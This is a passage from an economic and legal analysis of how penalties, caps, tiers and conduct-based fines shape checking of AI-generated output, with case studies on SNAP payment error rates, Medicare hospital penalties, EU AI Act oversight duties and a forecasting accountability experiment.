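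Dividing each harm by *q* gives a penalty of $100 for a trivial error and $100,000 for the wrong dose. The gap narrows if grave errors are easier to discover, as they often are when someone falls ill. With discovery probabilities of 5% for trivial errors and 50% for grave ones, the penalties would be $200 and $20,000. Omissions can require larger penalties because they are seldom discovered. At a discovery probability of 1%, an omission that does $10,000 of harm would call for a penalty of $1 million.

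The Oregon court sets two penalty amounts for lawyers, based on the type of error rather than its consequences. A lawyer pays as much for an invented case in a footnote as for one that the whole argument depends on.

For the smallest errors, the best penalty may be less than *h*/*q*, or even zero. In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) modelled people who choose how harmful an act to commit, when the authorities monitor all acts at the same rate but can vary prosecution and punishment. They found that the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does among minor acts, and that the law should permit some very minor ones. This result should be applied cautiously to AI output, because an AI system can repeat a minor error thousands of times, and ten thousand unpenalised errors of $10 each would do $100,000 of harm.

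### Penalties that are too high

A regulator worried about AI might prefer a penalty that is too high to one that is too low. But a penalty that is too high also has drawbacks in the 10,000-output example, where each escaped error does $100 of harm and *q* is 10%.

| Penalty per discovered error | Rounds of checking | Checking plus harm | Deployer's cost per output, including expected penalties |
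|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| $500 | 1 | $14,000 | $0.90 |
| $1,000 | 2 | $13,000 | $1.30 |
| $2,000 | 3 | $14,500 | $1.70 |
| $5,000 | 4 | $17,250 | $2.23 |
| $10,000 | 5 | $20,625 | $2.63 |

A $10,000 penalty, ten times the correct amount, makes the deployer spend so much on checking that society would be slightly better off with no penalty.

The values in the last column of the table affect how many outputs the deployer produces. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the care people take in an activity from how much of it they do. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes proper care pays nothing for accidents that still happen, and so may drive on a whim. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so drives only when the trip is worth its full cost, including the risk to pedestrians. Businesses pass this cost on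 to customers, so taxi fares rise by the expected harm and people take fewer rides.

A per-error penalty works like strict liability. If the penalty is $1,000, each letter costs the deployer 80 cents for two rounds of checking and 50 cents in expected penalties for errors that those rounds miss. The deployer will send a letter only if it is worth more than $1.30 plus the cost of producing it. If the law excused every deployer that did two rounds, the $1.30 would fall to 80 cents, and deployers would send letters worth a dollar even though those letters cost society $1.30. There may be many such letters when drafts are nearly free.

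An excessive penalty discourages useful work. At $5,000, the deployer stops sending letters worth between $1.30 and $2.23, even though they were worth sending. It may also give up AI in work where AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose that writing letters by hand costs $2 more per letter than drafting them with AI, and that staff make 250 errors in 10,000 letters, compared with 200 for the AI before any checking. If the penalty covers only AI errors, a deployer facing a $1,000 penalty uses AI, does two rounds of checking and lets 50 errors through. At $5,000, it goes back to writing by hand, and 250 errors reach patients. A penalty on all errors, whether made by staff or AI, would remove the reason to switch.

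The right size also depends on who receives the money. If the deployer's customers receive the penalty as damages, they pay for it in advance through higher prices, and the few who win a claim collect far more than they lost. Customers who dislike risk would rather not pay for that gamble. Simulations in Craswell's *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships* (1996) suggested cutting the multiplier by 4% to 40% in such cases, which would lower it from ten to between 6 and 9.6 in the example. A fine paid to the state avoids the gamble but leaves the victims uncompensated.

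### Estimating the chance of discovery and the harm

Setting the penalty at *h*/*q* usually means guessing *q*, because regulators see only the errors that people report. The table suggests that a rough guess may be enough. If *q* is 10%, a regulator who believes it is 5% will set the penalty at $2,000, which adds $1,500 to a total cost of $13,000. One who believes it is 20% will set the penalty at $500, which adds $1,000. A tenfold mistake in either direction eliminates the whole benefit. Since the penalty is a ratio, doubling the estimate of harm has the same effect as halving the estimate of *q*.

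Juries probably shouldn't make the estimate. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi asked 353 people eligible for jury service to apply a formula for punitive damages to a series of cases. Few got the right figure, and many dropped the formula when they saw a different number in a lawyer's demand or in press coverage of similar awards. Lawyers would also dispute *q*. In one of Craswell's examples, a defendant that did $5 million of harm saves $5 million by persuading the court that its chance of punishment was 25% rather than 20%.

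A published tariff avoids both problems. Craswell points out that a central body can commission statistical studies of how often offenders pay, and can raise or lower the tariff until behaviour looks right. It could also check a random sample of outputs to estimate how many errors go undetected. However, someone has to define the tariff's categories in advance, and some cases will fit them badly.

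Multiplied penalties may also fail to deter at all. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other outcomes, and found no significant deterrent effect. The finding concerns punitive damages awarded by juries, which Viscusi describes as close to random. It is weaker evidence about a fixed tariff, because a deployer can look up the tariff before deciding how much to check.

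Harm per error is also hard to price, especially when it is a wasted trip or an hour on the telephone. The time it takes to correct an error gives a lower bound, and a regulator can estimate the harm for a type of error without measuring each case. Overestimates and underestimates within a type largely cancel out if the estimates are not biased in one direction. Sorting errors by type does not require much precision either. In the batch with 99 trivial errors and one wrong dose, any penalty above $5,000 for the dose and below $500 for each trivial error would lead the deployer to the best plan, although the exact penalties would be $100,000 and $100.

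## What happens at caps, tiers and cut-offs?

A penalty of *h*/*q* gives a deployer the right incentive only if the total owed keeps rising with every discovered error. Under most real penalties, the total stops rising at some point or rises in jumps. An Oregon court, for example, capped a lawyer's fine for made-up citations. Over any range where more errors don't raise the total, the penalty works like a flat one.

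### A $10,000 cap

Suppose the law keeps the $1,000 penalty per discovered error in the 10,000-output example but caps the total at $10,000. The total penalty then rises with each of the first ten discovered errors and stays at $10,000 after that. The cheapest option under each rule is in bold.

| Rounds of checking | Expected discovered errors | Expected penalty with cap | Total cost, no cap | Total cost with cap |
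|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $10,000 | $20,000 | **$10,000** |
| 1 | 10 | $8,700 | $14,000 | $12,700 |
| 2 | 5 | $5,000 | **$13,000** | $13,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | $2,500 | $14,500 | $14,500 |

With the cap, the deployer stops checking. The first round costs $4,000 and lowers the expected penalty by only about $1,250, because most of the errors it catches were beyond the cap. The second round lowers it by about $3,800, which is still less than the round costs. All 200 errors go uncaught and do $20,000 of harm.

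Preventing one more error now saves the deployer *qf* times the chance that fewer than ten of the other errors are discovered. If twenty discovered errors are expected, that chance is about 0.5%, so the saving is 50 cents. The saving rises to $46 if ten are expected and to $97, almost the full $100, if five are. A capped penalty therefore works like a flat penalty for a deployer with many errors and like a per-error penalty for a deployer with few.

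A cap can preserve the incentive to check even if it is too low to cover every error. In the example, the deployer goes back to two rounds under any cap above about $13,100, because paying the cap then costs more than checking properly. The cap needed rises with volume. A deployer with 1,000 outputs would do two rounds under a $10,000 cap, since its penalties would almost never reach that amount. For a deployer with 100,000 outputs, the cap would have to be about $130,000.

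If the legislature will not raise the cap, a smaller penalty per error may work better than a larger one. At $500 per error, the total penalty reaches the $10,000 cap at the twentieth discovered error. The deployer's total cost is about $9,100 with no checking and $9,000 with one round, so it does one round. At $1,000 per error, it does none. A penalty of $10,000 per error would amount to a flat penalty, because the first discovered error would reach the cap.

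### Deployers that cannot pay

In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, engage too much in risky activities, and have too little reason to buy liability insurance. A deployer that can pay at most $10,000 in penalties, whatever it spends on checking, would make the same choice as one with a legal cap of $10,000.

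The result changes slightly if checking and penalties come out of the same $10,000. After paying for one round of checking, the deployer has only $6,000 left to lose, so checking and penalties together average about $9,900, compared with $10,000 without checking. The deployer would do one round, but might easily not bother for a saving of only about $100.

AI probably makes this problem more common. A firm that produced 10,000 letters by hand needed a payroll and usually had some assets, but two people with an AI subscription can produce as many letters while owning almost nothing. Raising the penalty per error has no effect on a firm that already expects to lose everything. Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer based the premium on the firm's error record. A smaller fine for failing to check could also help, because a poor firm could still pay it.

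### A line at 6%

US food assistance will soon have a penalty that rises in jumps. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in the 2025 fiscal year. State caseworkers decide who qualifies and for how much, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. *Public Law 119–21* (2025) requires states to pay a share of the cost from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6% or more.

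Auditors calculate that rate by checking a random sample of households, adding up the overpayments and underpayments, and dividing the sum by the benefits paid. Monthly errors of $58 or less do not count if the household was eligible (Corinth, *Paying for Payment Errors*, 2026). The table shows the tiers and the number of states in each based on their 2025 rates, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

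| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | none | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | 15%, after a delay | 6 and Washington, DC |

The share applies to all of a state's benefits, so crossing a line by a hundredth of a point can cost tens of millions of dollars. Nevada's error rate in 2025 was 6.22%. CBPP, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the charge, estimates in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that Nevada would owe about $50 million a year. That implies benefits of about $1 billion, so Nevada could get below 6% by preventing a little over $2 million in wrong payments. It would save more than $20 for each dollar of error it prevented, but reducing errors further below 6% would save nothing more on this charge.

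New York's error rate was 13.18%, far above the 10% threshold. CBPP puts the state's charge at about $1.15 billion, which implies benefits of about $7.7 billion. If New York cut its rate to 10.1%, it would prevent about $240 million a year in wrong payments but still owe 15% of benefits. If the rate fell just below 10%, the charge would drop by about $380 million. The new charge adds no incentive to reduce errors between thresholds, though an older system of penalties for high error rates still provides a small one.

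The tiers have one advantage over a single cut-off: a state with no hope of reaching 6% may still aim for 8% or 10%.

### A reward for the worst error rates

For the first two years, some states do better by having more errors. A state pays nothing until fiscal year 2029 if its 2025 error rate, multiplied by 1.5, is at least 20%, and nothing until fiscal year 2030 if its 2026 rate meets the same test. The threshold is therefore 13⅓%. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) gives it as 13.33%, and ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) gives it as 13.34%. On a strict reading, 13.34% is right for rates published to two decimal places, because 13.33 × 1.5 is 19.995.

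New York's error rate was about 0.15 points below the cut-off. If the rate had otherwise stayed the same in fiscal 2026, roughly $12 million more in wrong payments by its caseworkers would have lifted it over the cut-off and saved the state about $2.3 billion in charges over two years. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% in 2024 to 6.86% in 2025, the largest improvement of any state, and now faces a charge of about $100 million. Georgia, with a rate of 15.21%, owes nothing for the first year. CBPP estimates that Georgia would owe about $500 million for fiscal 2029 if its 2026 rate fell just below the cut-off.

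Corinth notes that a state cannot lawfully make errors on purpose, and that a state that tried but fell short of the line would have to pay the higher share. The more realistic danger is that states already above the line put off improvements. The rule grew out of a Republican proposal to exempt only Alaska, which had the highest error rate. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Senate parliamentarian rejected that proposal but later allowed a delay for every state above the line.

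Congress may still change the timetable. Higham (2026) reported in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a bill on 6 December to postpone the charge for all states until fiscal 2030. An earlier Senate committee bill would have limited the delay for high-error states to those above the line in both 2025 and 2026, and would later have raised the top share to 20%.

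### Getting under a line without fixing errors

A state can lower its error rate by changing the denominator. Corinth shows that enrolling another household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore gain by enrolling people whose circumstances are easy to verify. Enrolling eligible people with irregular pay or complicated households is riskier, and wrongly refusing them does not count as an error in the rate.

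The formula also favours paying too much over paying too little. If a household is due $300, overpaying it by $100 is an error of 25% of the $400 paid, while underpaying it by $100 is an error of 50% of the $200 paid. Overpaying by $58 even lowers the state's error rate slightly compared with paying the correct amount, because it adds to total benefits without counting as an error.

An AI deployer under an error-rate limit could do much the same. A clinic with 40 errors in 1,000 letters has an error rate of 4%. If it also sends 1,000 error-free one-line reminders, the rate falls to 2%, but patients still receive all 40 errors. Under a per-error penalty, the reminders would not change what the clinic owes.

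It is too early to know how states have responded. SNAP's household caseload fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and critics suspect that states turned away eligible people to keep their error rates down. Corinth tested this by comparing states with different incentives. Caseloads fell by an average of 10.3% in states with 2024 error rates between 6% and 13.33%, which had the most to gain from reducing errors. They fell by 7.0% in states below 6% and by 7.2% in states above 13.33%. Without Arizona, where the caseload halved, the 10.3% average becomes 9.0%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

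This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but the comparison cannot detect a response common to all states. The same law also tightened work requirements and other rules. The comparison measures how many households received benefits, so it does not show whether states checked their payments more carefully.

### AI that checks caseworkers

Whether a state can get below 6% depends partly on what checking costs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a system in which AI helps check human caseworkers' decisions. This reverses the arrangement in the clinic, where people check the AI's work.

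The simulation uses federal audit records, which list the errors found in a sample of cases and their causes. Chohlas-Wood trained a statistical risk model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested three kinds of review on those from 2024, all before the state pays any benefits:

- In risk-based review, the model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
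- In AI-based review, a language model compares the documents in every file with the caseworker's decision and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check.
- In combined review, staff check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search the cases without flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below that level, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. In the 25 where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review cost about seven times as much at the median, and combined review was cheaper in 22. Review generally cost far less than even the lowest charge a state would face for staying above 6%.

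Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI's flags from the recorded errors, without having a language model read any case files, assuming that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that staff would need five minutes for each flag and would correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Without a flag, staff would need ten minutes to search each part of a case, such as earned income, and would have a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

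These assumptions account for much of the cost difference. Checking flags takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about eight minutes of staff time per corrected error. Searching without flags would take 20 minutes even if every part searched contained an error, and most contain none. Under each of a wide range of other assumptions, combined review still cost less in most of the jurisdictions where both methods reached the target. But the figures leave out the cost of building the AI system and of correcting errors once found. The records also exclude ineligible households, so the simulated error rates start lower than the official ones and are easier to bring below 6%.

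The AI's main weakness is omissions. If an applicant never mentioned a job, nothing in the file reveals the missing income, and Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI cannot flag it. Massachusetts stayed above 6% under AI-based review because staff ran out of detectable errors to correct. In California, AI-based review reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needed. AI-based review succeeded in only 14 of the 27 jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood narrowed the range of errors the AI could detect, and in all 27 when the range was broader.

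### Two penalties for American hospitals

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, penalises hospitals in two ways. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which resembles a capped per-error penalty, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected. The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which resembles a flat penalty, cuts payments to hospitals with high rates of infections and other harm during patients' stays.

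Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, studied the readmissions penalty, and Gupta's online appendix (2020) gives the formula. For each condition covered, such as heart failure, the programme multiplies the hospital's payments for that condition by the percentage by which readmissions exceed the expected number. It then divides the sum by total payments to get the rate of the cut. If heart failure brings in 5% of a hospital's payments and readmissions are 10% above expectation, the hospital loses 0.5% of its Medicare payments.

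One more readmission can cost a hospital several times what it is paid for a stay. Suppose a hospital receives $5 million for 500 heart failure stays, at $10,000 each, and the programme expects 100 readmissions. Each readmission above 100 adds 1% to the excess, which costs the hospital about $50,000, five times the payment for a stay. A hospital gains nothing by improving if it is already below the expected number, or if its calculated penalty is so far above the 3% cap that it cannot get back under it. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Does Not Provide the Right Incentives* identifies this multiplier and the cap as two ways the programme differs from similar schemes that do lead to the best outcome for society.

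According to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, hospitals in the worst-performing quarter for hospital-acquired conditions lose 1% of their Medicare payments. A hospital with $100 million in payments loses $1 million whether it is just inside the worst quarter or the worst in the country. Unlike the flat penalty *F*, the cut grows with a hospital's payments, so it takes the same share from large and small hospitals. But a quarter of hospitals lose the money every year, even if all of them improve.

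Gupta compared hospitals with different exposure to the readmissions penalty. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths after heart attacks also fell. Better care accounted for only about half of the penalty's effect on readmissions. According to an earlier version of the paper, the other mechanism was a change in which patients hospitals admitted. A hospital can lower its readmission count by treating returning patients without admitting them, even if they are no healthier.

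Other researchers doubt that the penalty did so much. Estimates of its average effect on readmissions range from almost nothing to a fall of one percentage point. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (2021) argues that the methods in most earlier studies often could not isolate the penalty's effect. For example, readmissions vary by chance, so a hospital with an unusually bad record tends to improve even without a penalty. The study instead looked for a bend in hospitals' results at the point where the penalty starts to rise, and found little effect.

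The evidence is weaker still for the flat 1% cut. *Changes in Hospital Safety Following Penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran et al., 2019) compared hospitals just above and just below the cut-off in the first year and found no significant difference afterwards in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths. This shows that paying the penalty made little difference to hospitals near the cut-off. The comparison is less informative about the threat of the penalty, because hospitals on both sides faced nearly the same threat the following year.

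Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, came closer to testing the threat itself. Gai compared infections before and after the programme began, both for two kinds of surgery it covers and for surgery it does not. The programme had no significant effect, though the data end in September 2015, only a year after the first penalties.

The better evidence for the readmissions penalty is what the theory would predict, but the programmes differ in much more than the shape of the penalty:

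- Readmissions are common, at nearly one in five pneumonia patients before the penalties, while the infections are much rarer, so chance affects a hospital's infection score more.
- The maximum cut for readmissions is three times the cut for hospital-acquired conditions.
- A hospital can reduce readmissions partly by changing whom it admits, and has no equally simple way to reduce infections.
- Medicare has often changed how it scores hospital-acquired conditions. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, suggest that these changes may partly explain why later studies found no clear link between the penalty and the quality of care.

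Both penalties also fall more heavily on some kinds of hospital. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Serpa, Gemeinhardt and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,117 hospitals and found that those that were both major teaching hospitals and served many poor patients were twice as likely to receive the 1% cut as those in neither group. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* found that hospitals serving poor patients reduced readmissions at least as much as others under the readmissions programme, yet Medicare penalised a larger proportion of them every year from 2013 to 2016. A cut-off based on other hospitals' results may penalise a hospital for having sicker patients, even when it is improving quickly.

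### Penalties that depend on a sample

SNAP auditors examine only a sample of households, and a regulator of AI output would probably have to do the same. Manufacturers have long inspected goods by sampling. *Penalties, rewards, and inspection* (Starbird, 2001) models a supplier that chooses its batch size and target quality, given the penalties, rewards and inspections in its contract. In the model, the penalty needed to get the quality the buyer wants depends on how the buyer inspects. A buyer who inspects samples can replace some of the penalty with a reward for good batches.

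The 10,000-output example shows how strong this dependence can be. Suppose a regulator takes a random sample of the outputs, finds every error in it, and charges one flat penalty if there are any errors. The deployer knows the sample size in advance.

| Outputs in the sample | Chance of a penalty, no checking | Chance of a penalty, two rounds | Flat penalties that buy two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
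| 20 | 33% | 10% | $46,100 to $85,900 |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | $16,900 to $23,100 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 92% | none |

With a sample of 100, a flat penalty of $20,000 leads the deployer to do two rounds of checking, because the sample is small enough for each round to reduce its chance of paying. With a sample of 20, the same penalty would lead to no checking, because the regulator so rarely finds an error. With a sample of 500, the deployer would do no checking at $20,000 but would jump straight to five rounds once the penalty passed about $27,300. A regulator that charges a flat penalty per batch could therefore weaken the incentive to check by inspecting a larger sample, unless it also allowed a few errors in that sample or charged for each error it found.

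## Can a fixed fine work if it is tied to the checking itself?

In the 10,000-output example, a fixed fine for checking too little can lead the deployer to do two rounds of checking, the best amount for society. No flat penalty on errors does this. Suppose a regulator inspects the deployer with probability *a* and imposes a fine *A* if it finds fewer than two rounds. The deployer then expects to pay *aA* if it does fewer than two rounds and nothing if it does two. Two rounds cost $8,000, so the deployer does them if *aA* is at least $8,000. The fine must therefore be at least $80,000 if the chance of inspection is 10%, or $16,000 if it is 50%.

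The table compares a $100,000 fine backed by a 10% chance of inspection to a flat $10,000 penalty on errors. A deployer that does no checking pays $10,000 on average under either rule.

| Rounds of checking | Cost of checking | Total cost, conduct-based fine | Total cost, flat penalty on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10,000 | **$10,000** |
| 1 | $4,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 2 | $8,000 | **$8,000** | $17,900 |
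| 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $21,200 |

After two rounds, the deployer cannot owe the conduct-based fine, but it still has a 99.3% chance of paying the flat penalty on errors.

*Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) gives a formula for cases where a standard of care already exists. Liability should equal the cost of meeting the standard divided by the amount by which meeting it lowers the chance of having to pay. If a $100 precaution lowers that chance by one in 10,000, liability should be $1 million. In the example, two rounds of checking lower the chance of a conduct-based fine from 10% to zero, so the fine should be $8,000 ÷ 0.1, or $80,000. They lower the chance of a flat penalty on errors by only 0.7 percentage points, so two rounds are better than none only if that penalty exceeds about $1.2 million.

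A conduct-based fine also works better across deployers of different sizes. Two rounds cost 80 cents per output, so *aA* must be at least $80 for a deployer with 100 outputs and $80,000 for one with 100,000. If a regulator set the fine high enough for the largest deployer and applied it to everyone, all of them would do two rounds and stop, because a third would gain them nothing. Many people would find it unjust to fine a sole practitioner that much for skipping $80 of checking, but the fine would not cause the excessive checking that an inflated per-error penalty does.

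### Strict liability and negligence

A per-error penalty works like strict liability. Under negligence, the deployer pays for an error only if it also fell short of a standard of care. Nobody has to inspect deployers in advance, because the court examines how much the deployer checked after someone discovers an error.

A flat penalty can work if it excuses deployers that checked enough. Suppose the deployer owes *F* if at least one error comes to light, unless it can show that it did two rounds of checking. A deployer that does no checking expects twenty discovered errors, so it is practically certain to owe *F*. Any *F* above $8,000 then leads it to do two rounds. Without the excuse, *F* would have to exceed $32,700 to lead to any checking, and the deployer would then go straight from no rounds to seven. The flat penalty fails in the earlier example because careful deployers pay it too.

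Under a negligence rule, a careful deployer may still send letters that are not worth their full cost, a drawback Shavell identified for drivers. Negligence also works less well where errors seldom surface. If a deployer produces 100 outputs and checks none, there is only an 18% chance that anyone discovers an error, so a court would rarely have the chance to consider whether it checked.

### When to set a price and when to forbid

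Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defines a price as a sum people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. By these definitions, strict liability is a price and negligence is a sanction.

*The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, says that prices and sanctions affect behaviour differently. With a price, doing a little more costs a little more, so many people respond when the price changes. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour. The jump is usually more than large enough to keep people on the permitted side, so a moderate change in its size has little effect, but people do respond if the line moves. In the 10,000-output example, raising *aA* from $15,000 to $50,000 doesn't change the deployer's behaviour, while moving the standard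 from two rounds to three leads the deployer to do three.

Cooter advises officials to set a price when they can measure harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and to impose a sanction when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case. A flat penalty on errors uses neither kind of knowledge. It doesn't vary with the harm, as a price would, and it doesn't specify any behaviour that would protect the deployer from the penalty.

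### What happens if the standard is wrong

To set a per-error penalty, the regulator has to estimate harm and the probability of discovery. To set a standard of two rounds, it also has to know what checking costs and how many errors each round catches. Mistakes can be expensive because deployers will follow even a bad standard if the fine is large enough. Compared with requiring two rounds, requiring one would cost society an additional $1,000, and requiring three would cost an additional $1,500. Requiring five would be slightly worse than having no rule and no checking.

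The right standard also differs between deployers. In the earlier variation with obvious and subtle errors, one round is best, and a two-round rule would add $2,200 to the total cost. Better AI can also make a standard obsolete. Suppose a new model makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 200. The first round of checking would then cost $4,000 and prevent $2,500 of harm, so it would be best not to check. A two-round rule would bring the total cost to $9,250, compared with $5,000 without checking. Under a per-error penalty, the deployer would stop checking without any change to the rule.

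### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union has chosen to regulate conduct. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers and deployers of *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and education. A tool that only drafts appointment letters would probably fall outside the list. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight:

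- Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A breach can bring a substantial fine even if no error has harmed anyone.

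These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers can keep selling new copies of an exempt system if they leave its design unchanged, which gives them a reason not to redesign it, even to make its errors easier to spot.

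According to the regulation, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. Lawmakers had required effective oversight before anyone had settled what that meant in practice.

A vague standard can bring back the jump that makes flat penalties on errors work badly. Suppose the deployer thinks an inspector is equally likely to demand two, three or four rounds. If the expected fine for falling short is below $16,000, doing no checking is cheapest. Above $16,000, doing four rounds is cheapest, because it satisfies every inspector. The deployer won't choose two rounds at any level of fine, because they cost $8,000 and still leave a two-in-three chance of falling short in any inspection.

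### What an inspector can see

Even a clear standard is useless if the regulator can't tell whether deployers meet it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to override the system. An inspector can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error. In one experiment the paper cites, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when reading MRI scans with AI assistance.

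The gap matters because deployers can save money by pretending to check. Suppose a sham round, in which staff click "approve" without reading, costs $400 and catches nothing. Two sham rounds cost $800, which is $7,200 less than two real ones. If an inspector recognises a sham only one time in ten, *aA* has to be at least $72,000 instead of $8,000. At a 10% chance of inspection, the fine has to be at least $720,000.

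Large fines also become harmful if inspectors sometimes mistake real checking for a sham. If they make this mistake one time in twenty, *aA* has to be at least $144,000, and a deployer that does everything right pays an average of $7,200 in undeserved fines, nearly as much as it spends on checking.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a regulator could easily prove automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one wrong decision that bias caused it. Re-running the oversight process as an experiment would usually take too much time and money. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the times at which overseers approved each output. Such records can expose bad checking more easily than they can prove good checking. If a log shows 300 approvals in an hour, or one every twelve seconds, nobody compared those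 letters with the patients' files. If it shows four minutes per letter, the reviewer may have been reading or may just have left the letter open on the screen.

For some decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, a ratio of 75%. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed percentages. A wrong dose in a letter is easier to identify, because the patient's file contains the right one.

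They also warn that developers may treat the duty as one of telling users that automation bias exists. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. By that definition, a regulator can't enforce the duty without measuring results at some point.

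A regulator can tie a fixed fine to checking by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the staff catch. In the 10,000-output example, two rounds of checking catch three-quarters of errors and one round catches half. Suppose the regulator plants 40 errors and passes any deployer that catches at least 25. A deployer that does two rounds passes about 97% of the time, one that does a single round passes about 8% of the time, and one that only pretends to check always fails. The test works only if staff can't tell when it is happening. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the gold standard, but they doubt that European lawmakers would demand anything so costly for every high-risk system.

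### Forecasters judged on results or on method

Psychologists have long studied a similar choice, whether to hold people accountable for their results or for how they work. Much of the earlier research favoured judging people on how they work, but it consisted mainly of short laboratory experiments on stable tasks with known answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test. Over ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Ebola would reach a European Union country. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts at any time.

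All of them had the same training in good forecasting practice, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group was accountable only for accuracy. The second was accountable only for method, which was scored out of 100. Half of that score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The third group was equally accountable for accuracy and method.

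The table gives the error in each group's average forecast, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. It also shows how often people who read a forecaster's reasoning changed their own forecast.

| Judged on | Forecasters | Error score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 619 | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 622 | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Method | 609 | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The error score was about 19% higher in the group judged on method than in the group judged on accuracy, and the gap grew over the ten months. Individually, though, forecasters judged on method did only slightly worse on average than those judged on accuracy, and those judged on both did about as well. Being judged on method did make people explain themselves more persuasively.

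Forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate in every group, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Perhaps people who follow a practice because it helps them differ from people who follow it to earn a score. The result should worry regulators who count training sessions and signatures, especially since Chang and colleagues had three years of data for choosing what to reward, more than most regulators have.

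A separate comparison in the tournament suggests that any accountability may be better than none. Groups with no accountability had an error score of 0.411, compared with 0.282 for similar groups judged on accuracy. But Chang and colleagues caution that the participants were not well matched, and those without accountability also received no feedback.

The tournament differs from checking AI output in ways that probably favoured judging people on results. The forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question, and those judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. A clinic that hears about one escaped error in ten, perhaps months later, gets far less feedback. Forecasting also has no procedure that reliably gives the right answer, whereas comparing a dose with the patient's file usually does. Chang and colleagues suggest that judging people on their method may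 work best where standard practice is closely tied to results. They also tested only one version of each system, and the forecasters faced scores and rankings rather than fines.

### Errors that are small, frequent and hard to trace

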